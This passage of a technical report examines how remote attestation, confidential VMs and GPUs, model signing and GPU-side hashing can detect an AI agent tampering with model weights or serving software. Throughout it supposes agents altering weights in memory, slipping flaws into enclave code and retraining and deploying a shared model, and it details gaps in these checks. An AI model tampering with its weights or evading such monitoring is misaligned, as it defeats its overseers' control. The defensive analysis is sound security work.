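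There is a little evidence from real fleets. In *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines*, Google says that most attestation failures in its data centres come from bugs in software rollouts, but it doesn't say how many failures there are. IBM's account of its Keylime deployment gives no failure rate either. Sasaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates made Keylime fail machines that nobody had attacked. The same work also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection through IMA.

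Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem if real tampering is rare. In a hypothetical fleet of 10,000 machines, if one in a thousand fails the check each day because of a botched update, there will be 3,650 false alarms a year. If an agent tampers with one machine that year, the resulting alarm will look much like the others.

There are several ways to reduce the noise:

- **Generate the reference values automatically.** At Google, the system that decides what software a machine should run also produces a signed policy with the expected measurements. A planned update therefore comes with its own reference values. If failures start to rise during a rollout, Google's systems stop it automatically.
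- **Check signatures instead of individual hashes.** The verifier then accepts any file from an approved signer. Ozga and colleagues built a service that adds the necessary signatures to existing packages, and it could handle 99.76% of those in the main and community collections of Alpine Linux. The cost is that a signature doesn't show whether a file is current, so their service also compares several download sites to find the latest version.
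- **Ignore files that change often.** Keylime lets an operator exclude files or whole directories. This is easy to do and risky. If somebody excludes the model-serving directory because it keeps causing alarms, the verifier will no longer object to a change there.

Google's approach seems the best of these for detecting an agent because it keeps the comparison exact, but it takes a lot of engineering and tight control over every machine. Most organisations have neither. In 2025, two Red Hat engineers, Sturmann and Peters, still listed policy generation and update handling among the things needed to make remote attestation feasible, in *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge*.

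After an alarm, Google's repair system automatically tries to reinstall the software on the failed machine. This is sensible because it removes the unwanted change whatever the cause. But if nobody investigates further, an attempt at tampering could be mistaken for another failed update. An operator worried about agents should at least check whether the machine was due for an update when its measurements changed.

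### Would this reveal changed system software?

Yes, for the software that starts the machine, and sometimes for the rest. The answer depends on which part the agent changes:

| What the agent changes | What records the change | When a verifier could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, boot loader or kernel | Measured boot | After the next restart |
| The model-serving program, or a library it uses | IMA, if its rules cover the file | At the first check after the machine loads the changed file |
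| A kernel or program that is already running | Neither | Possibly never, if the files on disk stay the same |

The delay in the first row could be long, because a server may run for months without restarting. Until it restarts, its quotes correctly describe the old kernel, which is still running. Some restarts also leave the old values in the registers, because Linux can start a new kernel directly, without going back through the firmware. The verifier then needs the logs from before and after the switch to interpret those values.

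For the first two rows, the verifier also needs current reference values and has to run somewhere the agent can't alter it. If it accepts anything with a valid signature, it may miss a switch to an old, vulnerable version. Some published attacks on boot software and TPMs defeat the record entirely.

On a physical server with its own TPM, administrator rights alone don't let an agent rewrite the registers or copy the signing key. Rented virtual machines usually have a software TPM instead, and Keylime's developers point out that most of these no longer have a chain of trust that starts in hardware. An agent that administers only the virtual machine still can't reach the software TPM underneath it. An agent that controls the host might be able to, in which case the customer needs another way to check that the measurements are genuine.

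## Enclave and GPU attestation

An organisation that rents a virtual machine normally has to trust the host, because the hypervisor can read and change the virtual machine's memory. An agent that controlled the host could therefore alter a model's weights while they were in use. Chip makers designed confidential virtual machines to remove the need to trust the host. A confidential virtual machine is an enclave that contains a whole virtual machine, and the hardware authenticates its attestation report with a key that the host can't use.

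### How Intel TDX shuts out the host

Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that the processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key that exists only inside the processor. The data is readable inside the processor but encrypted in main memory, and the processor can detect most changes to the encrypted copy.

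The hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machine, but it has to go through the TDX Module, software that Intel signs. Whenever the processor switches away from the virtual machine, the TDX Module saves the machine's state in encrypted memory and clears or isolates what remains in the processor, so the host can't read or change a calculation halfway through.

The host still allocates memory and processor time, and it passes in data from disks and the network. An agent that controls the host could stop a model from running or withhold a file from it, but shouldn't be able to edit the model's weights in memory.

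In exchange, customers have to trust Intel. Much of the relevant source code is public, but customers have to trust that the version Intel signed matches the code they reviewed.

### Measurements before and after launch

A TDX report contains two kinds of measurement. The first, the Measurement of Trust Domain (MRTD), covers the virtual firmware. Before the virtual machine starts, the hypervisor loads the firmware into the machine's first pages of memory. The TDX Module hashes these pages in 256-byte blocks, together with their addresses, and adds the results to the MRTD register. Once the hypervisor closes the register, nothing can extend it. The hypervisor chooses which firmware to load but doesn't calculate the hash, so altered firmware would produce a different MRTD.

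The virtual machine has four run-time measurement registers (RTMRs). They start at zero, and software inside the virtual machine extends them as it would a TPM's registers.

The virtual firmware performs measured boot without a TPM. It records its configuration in the first register and uses the second for the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and the first small set of files the kernel loads. Software that runs later can extend a register with other measurements, such as the hash of a weight file.

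The MRTD is more trustworthy than the RTMRs because the TDX Module calculates it before any of the virtual machine's own software runs. That software supplies the RTMR entries, so an altered component can falsify later entries, as with a TPM.

### From a local report to a signed quote

Cheng and colleagues describe how a verifier elsewhere obtains these measurements:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to a program inside the virtual machine.
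2. The program puts the nonce in a 64-byte field called REPORTDATA and asks the TDX Module for a report.
3. The processor adds details of its own version and a message authentication code, a kind of hash that requires a secret key. Only this processor has the key, so only software on the same machine can have the report checked.
4. A small Intel program called the Quoting Enclave, which runs on the same server in an enclave of its own, has the processor check the code. It then signs the report with its attestation key. The signed report is called a quote.
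5. The verifier makes the usual checks on the quote. It also checks the version details and that Intel hasn't revoked any of the keys.

The workload can put any data in REPORTDATA, and it often uses the hash of a public key that the enclave has just created. The verifier can then open an encrypted connection that only the holder of the matching private key can read, which makes it harder for an altered machine to present another machine's report as its own.

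A program could also put a hash of its weights in the field. But the hardware signs the field without checking it, so the signature shows only that software in this virtual machine supplied the value. The verifier has to use the other measurements to decide whether to trust that software.

A quote can also be out of date. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), if the server's operator updates the processor's microcode while the machine is running, the report doesn't reflect the change until the Quoting Enclave restarts. The virtual machine then receives no signal to request a new quote. A verifier should therefore ask for new quotes regularly, though even these depend on the cloud provider having applied the updates.

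AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, also encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. It keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page, so the hypervisor can't swap pages undetected. A security processor built into the chip produces and signs the report, without a separate quoting program.

SEV-SNP also provides four privilege levels within a virtual machine. Linux software can run a virtual TPM at the most privileged level. This helps against an agent that administers the operating system, because the measurements are inside the enclave but the operating system cannot tamper with them.

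### Why a GPU needs its own report

TDX protects the CPU and its memory, but large models mostly run on GPUs. A GPU can't calculate with encrypted weights, so it has to hold them unencrypted. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, which govern how the chip works. They may also be able to replace its firmware. A TDX quote could therefore be correct even while the host was editing the weights on the GPU.

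NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode on its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper-generation H100. In this mode, a firewall on the GPU blocks the host from protected memory and most control registers. NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the system from patents, open-source drivers and experiments. They read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space from outside the firewall. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what those registers do.

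The GPU produces its own attestation report, using an identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip during manufacture. It combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to create a second key, which it uses to sign the reports. Each report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration setting. The report also lists the driver and firmware versions, which the verifier uses to fetch the matching reference values. The verifier then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state and give it work.

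A GPU's settings matter as much as its firmware. Genuine firmware won't keep the host out if the GPU isn't in confidential mode. Debugging tools can also give access, because engineers build them to look inside a running chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper, lists the ability to turn on a GPU's debugging features among the flaws that could expose a model. A verifier should therefore require that confidential mode is on and debugging is off.

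Because the GPU's report doesn't cover the model, evidence about the weights has to come from the software in the virtual machine.

### How an encrypted session joins the two

The virtual machine and the GPU exchange data over a connection that the host can observe. When the GPU starts in confidential mode, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU establish a shared secret. They use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, with 44 keys on an H100.

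To load weights, the driver encrypts them and places them in shared memory that the host can read. The GPU copies them from there, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them into its protected memory. Each channel also has a counter that increases with every transfer, so the GPU rejects old data if someone resends it.

This session ties a particular GPU to a particular virtual machine, but a remote verifier doesn't see the session. It receives a TDX quote and a GPU report, and needs some reason to think they describe the same system. In the process that Gu and colleagues traced, a program inside the virtual machine checks the GPU. The verifier can rely on that program's result if the quote shows approved software and nobody has interfered with that software since. If an agent administers the virtual machine, the verifier can't assume that nobody has interfered.

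### An agent outside the enclave and an agent inside it

All of these protections keep the host away from the enclave's contents, but they don't protect those contents from software already inside. Cheng and colleagues count everything running in the virtual machine as something the customer has to trust. Gu and colleagues add that a compromised virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because it has full privileges to configure the GPU.

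If an agent with administrator rights inside a confidential virtual machine changes the weights in memory, the processor treats this as an ordinary write by the virtual machine to its own memory. The MRTD stays the same because it describes the launch. The RTMRs also stay the same unless a program measures the change and records it. The next quote can therefore have a new nonce, a valid signature and measurements that all match.

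An enclave can even make such an agent harder to catch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that enclaves disable breakpoints, traces and similar features so that outsiders can't monitor or alter the program. Security software on the host can't see into the enclave either. Monitoring must either run inside, where an agent with administrator rights might interfere with it, or rely on what passes in and out.

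Whether an agent is inside or outside an enclave depends on where its tools run, not where its weights are. If a model runs inside an enclave but its commands run on a different machine, the agent is outside and can reach its own weights only through requests the enclave accepts. An agent debugging the model-serving program may be inside the enclave, even if the enclave serves a different model.

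The obvious precaution is to keep agents out of any enclave that holds weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design helps because the enclave contains little more than a program to load and run the model, and it communicates with the host through a single predefined channel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer this to using a whole general-purpose virtual machine as the enclave, because an operating system and its services give an attacker more to exploit.

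An agent might help write the program that runs in the enclave. If people approve the new version, its hash becomes a correct reference value, and attestation will accept the program even if the agent put a flaw in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the source code available for audit and having more than one party build the program from it. If one compromised build machine adds something to the program, its build won't match the others. Comparing builds won't reveal a flaw in the source code that reviewers missed.

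### Releasing the key only after a valid report

Attestation on its own raises an alarm, and somebody then has to act on it. It can also prevent some kinds of tampering if the weights are encrypted and a separate service holds the key. Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular, and Anthropic describe the exchange like this:

1. The developer stores the encrypted weights in ordinary storage, and a key management service holds the key.
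2. The enclave opens a secure connection to the service.
3. It sends an attestation report that contains a public key it has just created.
4. The service checks the report, encrypts the weights' key with that public key, and sends it back. Only the enclave can decrypt it.

If an agent has replaced the serving program, the measurement doesn't match the expected value and the service doesn't send the key. Without the key, the altered program can't read the weights, even if nobody notices an alarm in time.

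The same arrangement gives the developer some protection against replaced weight files. With AES-GCM, a common encryption method, decryption fails if anyone without the key has changed the encrypted file. But an agent that controls the host doesn't need the key to start a different model in an ordinary virtual machine and send users' requests there. To rule that out, the users' own software has to check an attestation report before it sends anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic include this check as an option, mainly to keep users' data private.

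The arrangement is only as strong as the rules in the key service. Anyone who can edit those rules can give themselves access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the service:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but a stolen administrator account could change the rules with one edit.
- A service on the developer's own machine avoids that problem, but the developer has to build it securely and get the checking of reports right.
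- A service inside the enclave means that the key never leaves protected memory. It is also difficult to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

The first option provides little protection against an agent with broad rights over a company's cloud account. Wherever the service runs, the developer must also revoke access to the key for old versions of the enclave program. Otherwise an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw and use it to get the key.

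### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that it is for developers who want customers to be able to run a model on their own servers without getting the readable weights. OPAQUE designed the standard to protect weights from customers, but the service would also refuse the key to an agent that had altered the serving software.

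The manifest identifies the weights and lists the required hardware evidence and the approved measurements of the serving software. The model's developer and the key's custodian both sign it. When a machine requests the key, the custodian's service sends a single-use challenge. The machine must return evidence that covers the challenge, its software measurement and a new public key. If the policy requires a GPU, the machine must also supply GPU evidence.

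Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes a small example in which a service released the key to a request with the approved measurement. The service refused a second request, which had one changed measurement, with the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". It used its own record of which manifest to trust. Without such a record, a machine could supply a different manifest with valid signatures from the wrong people.

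This demonstration ran as an ordinary Python program with synthetic evidence, a placeholder key, and no enclave or model weights. The standard's 91 public tests also use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. They show that the software makes the right decision when it receives the expected inputs, much as Sokolov's emulated TPM did. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud, but the public demonstration can't confirm that.

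The serving program must renew its permission at set intervals. If it fails to, it must stop serving the model and erase its key. This limits how long a machine can keep using an old approval, but it depends on the program obeying the rule. Siddique acknowledges that the sample code can't prove that a real server has wiped the key from memory.

Siddique also warns that if the approved program has a function for exporting the weights, the attested copy has it too.

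### How far deployment has got

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth for importance among AI security priorities and a purpose-built, tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. These rankings don't measure how ready either technology is.

The basic parts are already available, including NVIDIA's services for checking GPU reports. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found only Google Cloud and Azure offering confidential H100s in production. Anthropic has published a design with Pattern Labs, but the paper sets out principles for running models rather than describing how Anthropic runs Claude, and it doesn't cover training.

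Large models need several GPUs, and the H100 had a weak point here because it doesn't encrypt NVLink, the fast links between its GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts them. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on one Blackwell server. Each had two GPUs and could see only its own pair.

Yin and Wang also found that no attestation report yet covers the host program that divides the GPUs into groups and sets the routes between them, or the routes themselves. An agent that controlled the host would therefore control a part of the system that the customer can't verify. Yin and Wang didn't show that anyone could use this gap to change weights, but they think cloud providers should tell customers about it.

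The sources disagree about whether Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says it does, while Yin and Wang describe memory protected only by a firewall. The difference matters mainly for attacks that need physical access to the chips.

NVIDIA's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and is the first product to do this for an entire rack. It entered production in 2026. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted system.

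Two teams outside NVIDIA have measured how confidential mode affects performance on Blackwell GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on the same server with the mode on and off. Yin and Wang ran similar tests on a faster Blackwell GPU. Both teams work for confidential computing companies.

| Workload | Slowdown | Measured by |
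|---|---|---|
| Running a model on four or eight GPUs, well configured | About 1.5–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running a model on one GPU with standard software | 35–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Running models at full load with default settings | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |

The range is wide because confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations but does slow the movement of data and commands into and out of the GPU. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications at 99.8% of normal speed. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, and this delay adds up in software that sends hundreds of small commands for each word it generates. When they bundled the commands together in a test program, confidential mode made each step 4% slower instead of 141%.

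Much of the slowdown from running a model in confidential mode therefore comes from software that engineers can fix. Yin and Wang nearly eliminated the slowdown for one model by changing one setting, although that setting also makes the model somewhat slower without confidential mode. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to about 8. With delays this small, speed is no longer a good reason to run a finished model outside an enclave.

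Training is harder because most of its slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, which better software can't remove. Confidential mode also stops GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly, so the traffic has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this slows training. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers, so their slowdown could be much worse than 13%. A new standard called TDISP would let GPUs and network cards connect to an enclave directly, but it needs hardware and drivers that weren't yet available for the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

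## Signed model weights, and changes made after the check

Software on the server has to hash a model's files to identify which model is loaded, because neither a TPM's boot record nor a GPU's report does so. Large models come as many files, so developers need a way to approve them all at once.

### One signature for many files

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises developers against signing each file separately. CoSAI is an industry group whose contributors include staff of Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and IBM. Separate signatures give users more to download and check, and they can allow files from different releases to be mixed. A server might have weights from one release and a configuration file from another, both with valid signatures, although nobody ever tested them together.

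CoSAI recommends signing a manifest instead, which is a list of the model's files with the hash of each:

1. The developer hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model works with.
2. The developer writes the file names and hashes into the manifest and signs it.
3. The user checks the signature on the manifest.
4. The user hashes their own copy of each file and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.

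If somebody changes a file and edits the manifest to fit, the signature fails.

Listing the hashes separately also saves time, because a computer can hash several files at once and a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. For extremely large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file. The developer can also calculate a root hash, a single hash that identifies the whole model. For attestation, an enclave can record the root hash in a run-time register, so the verifier needs only one reference value for the model.

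The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) defines a common format for such signatures. Under OMS, the manifest and signature go in a separate file (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The developer therefore doesn't have to alter or repackage the model, and the method works for any file format.

OMS accepts ordinary key pairs, certificates that a company issues itself, and Sigstore, an open-source system for signing software without a long-lived private key. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an account and receives a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. A public log records the signature. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model specifies which account and login service they expect. This is essential because anyone with a suitable account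 can use Sigstore, so a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but still describes the feature as experimental.

Both companies leave signature checking to the user. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads. Verifying the signature is a separate step that requires the user to install another tool, according to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*. OpenSSF, the foundation behind the standard, wants people to check a model when they upload it to a hub, when they choose it for deployment, and each time they use it. There seem to be no published figures on how many people do.

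NVIDIA also instructs users to download its certificate from the same catalogue as the model. Anyone who took control of the catalogue could replace both. A careful operator would get the certificate from another source or keep a copy from an earlier download.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that a particular signer signed these exact bytes, but not that the bytes are unchanged since training. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signature would be valid even if somebody had altered the weights between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication. A second signature at publication is still worthwhile, and comparing the two manifests would reveal any change in between.

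The signature also doesn't show whether the signer should have signed. In Irregular's experiment, the agent retrained a shared model and put it into service. A server that accepted only the original publisher's signature would have refused the new weights. If the server accepted anything signed by the company's release system, and that system signed whatever the agent released, the new weights would have passed the check.

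A manifest can carry other claims about a model, such as its training data or its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, and CoSAI advises users to decide which signers they trust and to stop trusting any that turn out to have made false claims. CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. It is less careful when it says that signing makes developers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". If a model was already harmful when its developer signed it, the signature is good evidence that the developer released it that way.

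And a signature can't show which model a server is running.

### An adapter that the signature doesn't cover

Suppose a company builds a customer-support assistant on an open-weights model. The publisher signed the base weights, and every hash matches. The company has added three parts of its own, which the publisher's manifest doesn't list:

| Part | What it does | Effect of an unapproved change |
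|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the base model | The model behaves as if somebody had fine-tuned it |
| Tokenizer, modified for the company's product names | Converts text to numbers and back | The same weights receive different input |
| Serving configuration | Selects the adapter and sets the model's standing instructions | The approved weights run under different rules |

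An agent could change the assistant's behaviour through any of these without touching the base weights. The publisher's signature would stay valid, and a report that the server had loaded the approved base model would still be true.

The OMS format allows one manifest to cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and even datasets, according to Maruseac and colleagues. But the parts have different owners, and a publisher can't sign an adapter that a customer makes later. The company therefore has to sign a second manifest that lists the base model's root hash and the company's own three parts. The verifier should then require the second manifest's hash instead of the publisher's.

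This gets harder if the server assembles models on demand. A company might have hundreds of adapters and choose one for each customer. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, current attestation systems can't cover such combinations of models, adapters and prompt templates while checking each part efficiently. The company would have to either approve every combination or approve the parts and attest the program that combines them.

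Conversion causes a similar problem. Many operators quantise a model before running it, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. This changes nearly every byte, so the publisher's hashes no longer match. CoSAI says whoever converts or fine-tunes a model must sign the new version. The operator then relies on its own signature and on the person or software that converted the model.

The signing software can also leave files out on purpose. By default it skips only git's version-control files, and Sigstore's documentation says that exclusions are for files that don't affect the model's behaviour or that the developer won't distribute. The list of exclusions needs the same protection as the reference values. The verifier should also reject unexpected files, as CoSAI suggests model hubs do with files that a manifest doesn't list.

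### Replaced weight files

Hashing can reveal replaced weight files very reliably, however small the change, if the server checks them as it loads them.

If an agent can only write to the disk, a check at loading is enough. If it administers the machine, it could alter the checking program, so the operator also needs evidence that this program is the approved one. An enclave's measurements can provide that evidence, and so can IMA's log if the machine's kernel is intact. Neither would reveal a later change to the program in memory. The verifier should also require the hash of the current release, because a signature on an old release normally stays valid.

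Detection may come late, because a running server keeps using the copy in its memory and a replaced file causes no alarm until a server next loads it. An operator who wants earlier warning also has to hash the stored files on a schedule.

### The gap between the check and the use

A server may hash the model files on disk and then run the model for weeks from copies in memory. Security engineers call this weakness "time of check to time of use", meaning that something can change after the check, either before or during the use.

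CoSAI advises verifying the model again just before loading it from disk into memory. This shortens the gap, but the files could still change between reads if the server reads them once to hash them and again to load them. It is better to read the weights into protected memory once, then hash and run that copy. For a large model, that means hashing the weights on the GPU.

### Hashing a model on the GPU

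A GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. SHA-256 normally works through a file in order, and each step needs the result of the one before, so a GPU can't split up the work. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, solve this with a Merkle tree, which divides the weights into blocks. With four blocks and a hash function H:

a = H(block 1), b = H(block 2), c = H(block 3), d = H(block 4)

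root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

The GPU can hash all the blocks at the same time, then hash the results in pairs, and so on up to the root. A change to any block changes the root. After an approved update to one block, the GPU only has to recalculate the hashes between that block and the root. *Sentry* uses blocks of 8,192 bytes, so an 8.6-gigabyte model has about a million blocks, but updating one takes only about 20 hashes besides the block's own. The root differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file, so the signer and the checker have to use the same method.

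Gan and Ghodsi compared their method, *Sentry*, with ordinary hashing on a CPU. The largest model they tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and took up to 26 seconds to hash on the CPU. The fastest version of *Sentry* was usually the one that hashed the weights in place in GPU memory, and it was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. For GPT2-XL, hashing in place needed 54 megabytes of extra memory, while a version that first gathered the weights into one block needed 8.6 gigabytes.

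The 269 figure is for SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the default for OMS, the best result on the same GPU was about 30, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The A100, a data-centre GPU, reached 52. The comparison may also overstate the GPU's advantage, since a CPU with many cores could hash several files in parallel, as CoSAI suggests. Even so, GPU hashing looks fast enough for a server to check its weights every time it loads them.

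*Sentry* covers tampering only until the weights reach GPU memory. It also assumes that the machine doing the check is secure, which an operator can't assume if an agent administers it. Gan and Ghodsi suggest running Sentry inside an enclave.

### Intel's design, and what it still needs

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two researchers at Intel Labs, builds on the same idea but proposes putting the check inside the same protected boundary as the running model. The method uses Merkle trees on the GPU, can spread the work over several GPUs, and reuses earlier results for parts of a model that haven't changed.

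The Intel researchers say that checking a 100-gigabyte model this way takes seconds, compared with several minutes on a CPU. That is plausible, since they say the connection between CPU and GPU runs at 32 gigabytes a second, and transferring the weights alone would take about three seconds at that speed. Their claim of less than a millisecond of delay per gigabyte is harder to believe, because Gan and Ghodsi's best results imply roughly ten milliseconds per gigabyte, although on different hardware.

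The hashing works on existing GPUs, but the attestation doesn't yet. The researchers say that hardware attestation of the check and protection of the check against tampering must both wait for TDX Connect, Intel's version of the TDISP standard for linking enclaves directly to GPUs. Without these features, the design can hash a model quickly, but anyone who controls the machine could interfere with the result.

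The paper's sample code also falls short of its aim in two places. The example that loads a model hashes the file and then reads it from disk again, which leaves open the gap the design is supposed to close. It also labels the file as verified before comparing the hash with anything, and checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. The code is presumably simplified, but it isn't safe to copy as it stands.

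The paper's streaming method for models that don't fit on one GPU has a more basic problem, because the server doesn't run the copy it checked. The method loads a piece of the model, hashes it, deletes it, and moves on to the next, so the server has to load the weights again to run them. Splitting the model across several GPUs, with each GPU hashing the part it will run, avoids the second load.

### Bit flips in GPU memory

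Even a perfect check at loading cannot detect changes made to the weights afterwards. An agent with enough access could edit them in memory. Research on "Rowhammer", a weakness of memory chips, shows that weights can also change without anyone writing to them, because heavy use of some memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring ones.

*GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated this on the NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that a single flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from about 80% to 1%. The model's file on disk was unaffected, so hashing it again would not have detected the change. Anyone who tested the model would notice the drop in accuracy, though, and the result doesn't show that an attacker can use a flipped bit to give a model a new behaviour of their choice.

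In response, NVIDIA recommended error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits with the data. These let the GPU repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two. Three or more flipped bits can defeat ECC, and in the worst case the GPU repairs the data incorrectly and reports nothing.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC isn't enough to protect some GPUs. With ECC off, they produced about 150 times as many bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000 as the most effective earlier attack. With ECC on, an RTX A6000 averaged one detectable but uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. They also found a silent error of the kind that ECC miscorrects. An ordinary program on the GPU could also gain control of the host. All of this required only permission to run programs on the GPU, not administrator rights.

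Bit flips occurred on four workstation GPUs: the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The A6000 was the only one Lin and colleagues could test with error correction (ECC) enabled. They found no flips on the GPUs they tested that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, so bit flips have not been demonstrated on the hardware that runs the largest models. Lin and colleagues warn that the error correction in newer GPUs could still fail if several bits flipped together.

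They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA published a security notice in August. There is no patch. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA advises using ECC together with settings that restrict the GPU's access to the host's memory, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. NVIDIA says the memory restrictions can block or substantially limit the attack's route to the host, but Lin and colleagues report that they reached the host with the restrictions on, through a silent error.

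### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones | Takes 6.25% of memory and slows the GPU by up to 10%; some larger errors pass silently |
| Monitoring of error counts | Can reveal an attack in progress | Misses silent errors; the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand |
| A separate GPU for each customer | Keeps strangers' programs away from the weights | Costs more, and doesn't help if the untrusted program belongs to the customer |
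| Stronger error correction or memory-integrity checks | Should correct or detect more errors | Needs new hardware, with extra memory and bandwidth costs |
| Hashing the loaded weights repeatedly | Reveals any lasting change, whatever caused it | Uses GPU time and leaves a gap between checks |

If the server hashes the loaded weights again, a single wrong bit changes the result, and separate hashes for each layer of the model would show which layer it is in. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is therefore too pessimistic in describing a silent error in a model as "a wrong weight nobody will find".

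The overhead of doing this looks manageable. The Intel researchers give an example in which software checks a running model every 30 seconds. At ten milliseconds per gigabyte, hashing 100 gigabytes would take about a second, or around 3% of one GPU's time. Nobody seems to have measured this on a busy server running a large model, so the real overhead could be higher.

Repeated hashing requires a reference hash to compare against. Some serving software converts or combines weights as it loads them, so the copy in memory may differ from the signed files even without tampering. In that case, the operator has to load the approved model on a trusted machine and record the hash of the loaded weights as the reference.

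Reloading the weights from checked files is a simpler remedy. Yin and Wang's tests suggest that loading can take only seconds, so a server could reload them quite often. Reloading removes an unwanted change but leaves no evidence of it.

### Weights changed in memory

Attestation as operators can buy it today would mostly miss this, because its reports rely on hashes from startup or loading.

Preventing changes to the weights works better than detecting them, at least against an agent outside the enclave. If the agent controls the host, an enclave with a GPU in confidential mode should keep it from writing to the weights. If it only runs jobs on a shared GPU, ordinary separation between programs should be enough, although the Rowhammer results on certain workstation cards are an exception.

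An agent with administrator rights inside the enclave is much harder to deal with, because it can change the weights and perhaps the program that hashes them. TDX Connect won't solve this, because it protects the check from the host, not from software already inside the enclave. Repeated hashing would reveal a lasting change only if the hashing program ran somewhere the agent couldn't reach, such as a more privileged level of the virtual machine, and could still read the GPU's memory. Neither *Sentry* nor Intel's design provides such a program. For now, keeping such agents out of the enclave is still the practical answer.

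## Attesting a training run

A server can check a finished model against a hash approved in advance. This doesn't work for the output of a training run, because nobody knows the final weights until the run ends. If an agent slips extra examples into the training data, the run produces an unfamiliar hash, but so does a run without tampering.

Repeating the run doesn't easily supply the missing reference value. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights produce different but equally valid models. Even from the same starting weights, runs on two types of GPU can diverge because the GPUs can round calculations differently.

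The inputs are easier to check because people can approve the training code, dataset and settings before the run starts, and the approved versions serve as reference values. Attestation can then show that this code, with this data and these settings, produced these weights. The run also produces a hash of the new weights, which becomes the reference value for later checks on the model.

### Laminator: a first proof of training

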